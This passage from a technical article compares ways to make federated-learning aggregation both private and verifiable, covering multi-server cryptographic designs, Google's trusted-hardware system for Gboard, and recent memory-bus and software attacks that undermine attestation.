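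PRoVeFL's more protective filters also need much more communication and computation than the simple limit. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, the servers' communication came to 0.26 gigabytes for FLTrust, 2.3 for the trimmed mean and 13 for Krum. For the trimmed mean, the encrypted computation alone took 161 seconds.

*PRoVeFL* counts the operations needed to verify the filter but doesn't report how long they take. It describes the verification work as independent of the number of clients, but for Krum the servers test every parameter for every pair of clients. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, that is 495 million tests. At a tenth of a millisecond each, roughly the speed of LightVeriFL's hashes, the tests would take about 14 hours of processor time, and the pairing operations would add more.

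### Can one organisation have independent servers?

All these designs fail if too many servers collude. Ma and colleagues, who built Armadillo for a single server, argue that companies can't easily rule this out. They call it "rarely realistic" for a company to run all the servers itself and isolate them from one another, and say that placing servers with outsiders adds engineering work and operational risk. They also note that industrial federated learning has consistently relied on a single server. *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* also describes two or more non-colluding servers as unrealistic in most cases, and proposes single-server protocols.

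Rathee and colleagues reply that companies already split trust in practice. They cite private internet address lookups and cryptocurrency wallets, as well as Prio's use in Firefox and in the COVID-19 exposure-notification system. These cases show that a company can find an outside operator when the public interest is strong or the work is light.

Federated learning requires more communication from that operator. In the test with 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, each Prio server sent the other about 10 kilobytes, while each ELSA server sent 12.8 gigabytes. An outside operator would have to send that much data in every round of training. It would also have little reason to, as Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argued about Google helping Meta. Mario needs even more operators, because it takes at least three servers to tolerate a malicious one.

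Servers with separate owners can also share faults. If all of Mario's servers ran the same faulty program, they could send the clients matching hashes of a wrong total.

The objection is weaker for a consortium. Five hospitals that want a shared model could each run a Mario server, so none would have to trust an outside contractor. Each hospital would then control both a client and a server, and a dishonest one could use them together. Mario's guarantees still hold in that case, but those of AlphaFL's fast version don't. AlphaFL's collusion-proof version took 29 seconds and sent 32 gigabytes for ten clients and 100,000 parameters, which hospitals with fast connections could manage.

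## Checking both with trusted hardware

In the designs so far, most of the extra work comes from checking numbers that no server may see. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor, avoids this work because a program inside it can read every input directly. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change it, even with full control of the operating system. The processor can also prove to outsiders which program it is running, which is called attestation. The main versions for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

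### One program for both checks

Attestation identifies software by its hashes. When a TEE starts, the chip hashes the first code it loads, and each layer of software then hashes the next, up to the program itself. The chip signs the first hash with a key that its maker has certified. A client compares the hashes with those of the published program. If the operator changes the program so that it adds 18 to every total, its hash no longer matches and the client sends nothing.

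Suppose the published program discards any input outside the range 0 to 10, adds the rest and signs the total. Four clients send it 3, 5, 4 and 54 in encrypted form. The program decrypts the inputs, drops the 54 and releases 12. Anyone who has checked the program's hash and the signature knows that 12 is the sum of the valid inputs the program received.

The range check takes one comparison per entry and needs no zero-knowledge proof from the client. The program could also sort the inputs to find a median, or run an accuracy test like SLVR's, directly on the plain values. It can draw the noise for differential privacy itself, so a publisher can't bias a figure and claim the difference is noise.

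The protection slows the program somewhat. In preliminary measurements, *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) found that programs that read a lot of data slowed down much more than programs that mostly compute, because the machine has to copy incoming data into protected memory.

### One upload to Google's system

Eichner and colleagues designed a system for Google that processes data from phones in TEEs. Its first reported use was in Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, which has to learn new words without revealing rare private ones. At its centre is the ledger, a long-running program that holds the decryption keys and itself runs in a TEE. An upload goes as follows:

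1. The phone stores words that its owner has typed but that its dictionary lacks. The server sends it a query, the ledger's public key with an attestation report, and an access policy, which lists the only programs that may process the answer.
2. The phone checks that the report comes from a genuine chip. It also checks that the ledger's software and the policy appear in a public log run by an independent non-profit. Nobody can quietly remove an entry from the log, so Google can't show one phone a policy that auditors never see.
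3. The phone encrypts its words with the ledger's key, binds the policy to them and uploads them. It can then go offline.
4. Google starts the processing program in other TEEs, which ask the ledger for the keys. The ledger compares their attestation with the policy, records the use and releases the keys.
5. The program limits what each phone can contribute, adds up the counts, adds noise and drops any word whose noisy count is below a threshold. Google receives only the remaining words and their counts.

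Suppose four phones report a word 3, 5, 4 and 54 times, and the limit is 10. The program counts the 54 as 10, which makes the total 22, and if the noise is −2 it releases 20. (With so few phones, the threshold would suppress the word, but the arithmetic is the same for millions.)

The ledger protects privacy by recording each use. Without this record, Google could run the program many times with fresh noise and average the noise away.

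### From counting words to training models

*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The previous method, in which phones added noise before uploading, took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. It also gave weaker protection against a server that looked at individual uploads. Its privacy parameter, ε, was 10 per device per day, which allows one phone's data to make a result up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. The new system's ε is ln 3 per device per week, which limits that factor to about 3.

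The program can also process text that no simple range rule could handle. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a version in which a language model inside the TEE sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, one upload at a time. The system releases only noisy totals per topic.

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, moved the training of Gboard's language models into TEEs. In the old system, phones computed updates in rounds, and only phones available at the right moment could take part. Training a Japanese model took 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available at some point. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. For an English model, training took three weeks instead of two months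 and needed a privacy budget a third as large, with no significant change in users' typing speed. So far the models have had at most 10 million parameters.

In this version, phones upload encrypted training data and the program computes the updates, so a malicious phone can no longer scale up its update to plant a backdoor. It can still send made-up text. If the hardware's security failed, the training data itself would be exposed, not just an update computed from it.

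Meta runs a similar system for statistics. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes how phones obtain proof that a server is running a known, auditable program before sending any data.

### What the proof covers

Outsiders can verify that Google's system protects privacy, but not that its total is right. Cheu and colleagues explain that the access policy fixes the privacy parameters but not the contribution limits or how each user's data is processed before aggregation. Differential privacy holds whatever those settings are, so an auditor who cares only about privacy doesn't need to know them.

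An auditor who wants to check the total needs to know the limit on each input. If Google set the limit to 4, the inputs 3, 5 and 4 would add up to 11 instead of 12 before noise, and the published policy would look the same. Daly and colleagues also let the operator keep the code that processes each user's data secret. That code could turn every 4 into a 10 without weakening the privacy guarantee.

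Google also controls which uploads reach the program, so it can leave some out, as the server in VeriFL can, or add fake ones. Eichner and colleagues designed the noise to protect a phone's data even if every other upload is fake, but fake uploads still change the total. The program also sends its result to Google, which could publish a different one unless the program signs it.

None of this matters much when Google wants the statistics for its own products. A consortium or statistics office that wanted to convince others of its figures would have to put the limits and the processing code in the public policy, have the program sign the total, and give clients a way to confirm that their uploads were counted, all of which the hardware allows.

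The proof also doesn't cover what happens on the phone. Barnes and colleagues noted that trusted hardware in the client could replace input proofs, but Eichner and colleagues say that TEEs aren't widely available on phones. According to Daly and colleagues, Intel's OpenFL uses them on the clients' machines so the server can confirm which code produced an update before accepting it.

### Who the clients have to trust

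Clients no longer have to trust Google's word about its software, but they have to trust several others:

- **The chip maker.** Intel or AMD has to build the protection correctly and keep its signing keys safe. Cheu and colleagues assume that the maker doesn't collude with the operator.
- **The attestation process.** The client's software has to interpret the report correctly and encrypt its data for the machine that the report describes. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research on a widely used connection protocol in which a client could verify a genuine server and then encrypt its data for a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.
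- **The published code and its reviewers.** Anyone can rebuild the programs from source and compare the hashes, but somebody has to read the code and notice the mistakes. Phones could also insist on an independent auditor's signature. Eichner and colleagues suggested this but said the production system didn't yet do it.
- **The people with access to the machine.** Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from their threat model because they considered them very sophisticated and knew of no defence.

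Cheu and colleagues add that the system doesn't protect against side channels, which are clues such as the length of encrypted data, a program's timing or its pattern of memory accesses.

### The memory-bus attacks

In 2025, researchers showed that physical attacks could be cheap. They placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory, where it could observe or interfere with the encrypted traffic.

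These attacks exploit compromises that the makers accepted to encrypt far more memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can learn to recognise values. The processor also can't detect when the data it reads is an old copy.

Battering RAM, a device from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, costs less than 50 euros, works on Intel and AMD servers, and leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affects systems with DDR4 memory, an older type. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke the attestation of Intel's SGX with second-hand equipment.

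Several of the same researchers then extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel servers whose security status was fully up to date. They note that earlier work had put the price of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. In September 2026, in *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues presented a device that takes minutes to install and doesn't slow the memory down. Earlier DDR5 attacks did slow it, which made them easier to notice.

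| Attack | Affected technology | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | under €50 | access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | under $1,000 | the attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | under $1,000 | attestation keys on Intel, a program's signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 | control over protected memory, and forged attestation on TDX |

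All four require physical access to the server and control of its system software. A technician could have both, and so could a government that compels the owner to cooperate.

The chipmakers replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Intel, as cited by Chuang and colleagues, an update can't change the memory encryption in existing chips.

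Some recent attacks don't require physical access to the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on SEV-SNP that lets whoever controls the host system read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another, which recovers data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

A forged attestation is the worst case for secure aggregation because privacy, input validation and the correctness of the total all fail together. The operator can run an altered program on a machine it fully controls and present a valid report for the published one. The clients' check succeeds, and the operator can then read the inputs 3, 5 and 4, accept an invalid 54 from a friend and announce any total. In Prio, a single corrupt server can falsify the total but can't read the inputs. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated their attack on blockchain and cloud services,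 not on Google's system, but that system uses SEV-SNP and TDX.

### Hiding the inputs from the program too

One remedy is to combine the hardware with cryptography. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system in which each phone sends one encrypted message and the server adds the ciphertexts inside a TEE. Small committees of phones help decrypt only the noisy total, much as in Armadillo. The program never handles an unencrypted individual input, so breaking the TEE alone wouldn't expose the inputs. Google is introducing the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work.

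This gives up the hardware's main advantage for input validation. A program that can't read the 54 can't compare it with 10, so the phones would again have to prove that their inputs are valid. Attestation would still show that the published program computed the total, but only if the hardware is secure.

### Operators that the hardware can and can't vouch for

Trusted hardware suits an operator that worries about bad clients and also wants to reassure the public. A malicious phone can't access the server's memory, so the limit on its input holds as long as the operator is honest, even if the TEE has flaws. The public gets a program it can inspect, and protection from curious employees, careless changes and many kinds of break-in. To cheat, an operator would have to attack its own servers and risk discovery by the staff involved, instead of quietly editing its software.

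The hardware is a poor fit if the operator might carry out such an attack. A contractor that stands to gain from sabotaging a hospital consortium's model, for example, may be willing to spend $159 and a few minutes with the server. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a chip is in a secure data centre, but this doesn't help if the suspected operator owns the data centre.

The consortium could instead require the contractor to run its program on rented machines in another company's data centre. The contractor would then have no physical access to the machines, and the cloud company would have no stake in the model. Like Prio, this relies on two companies not colluding, but the second company only has to rent out servers, which is its ordinary business, so Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' objection to involving a second company doesn't apply.
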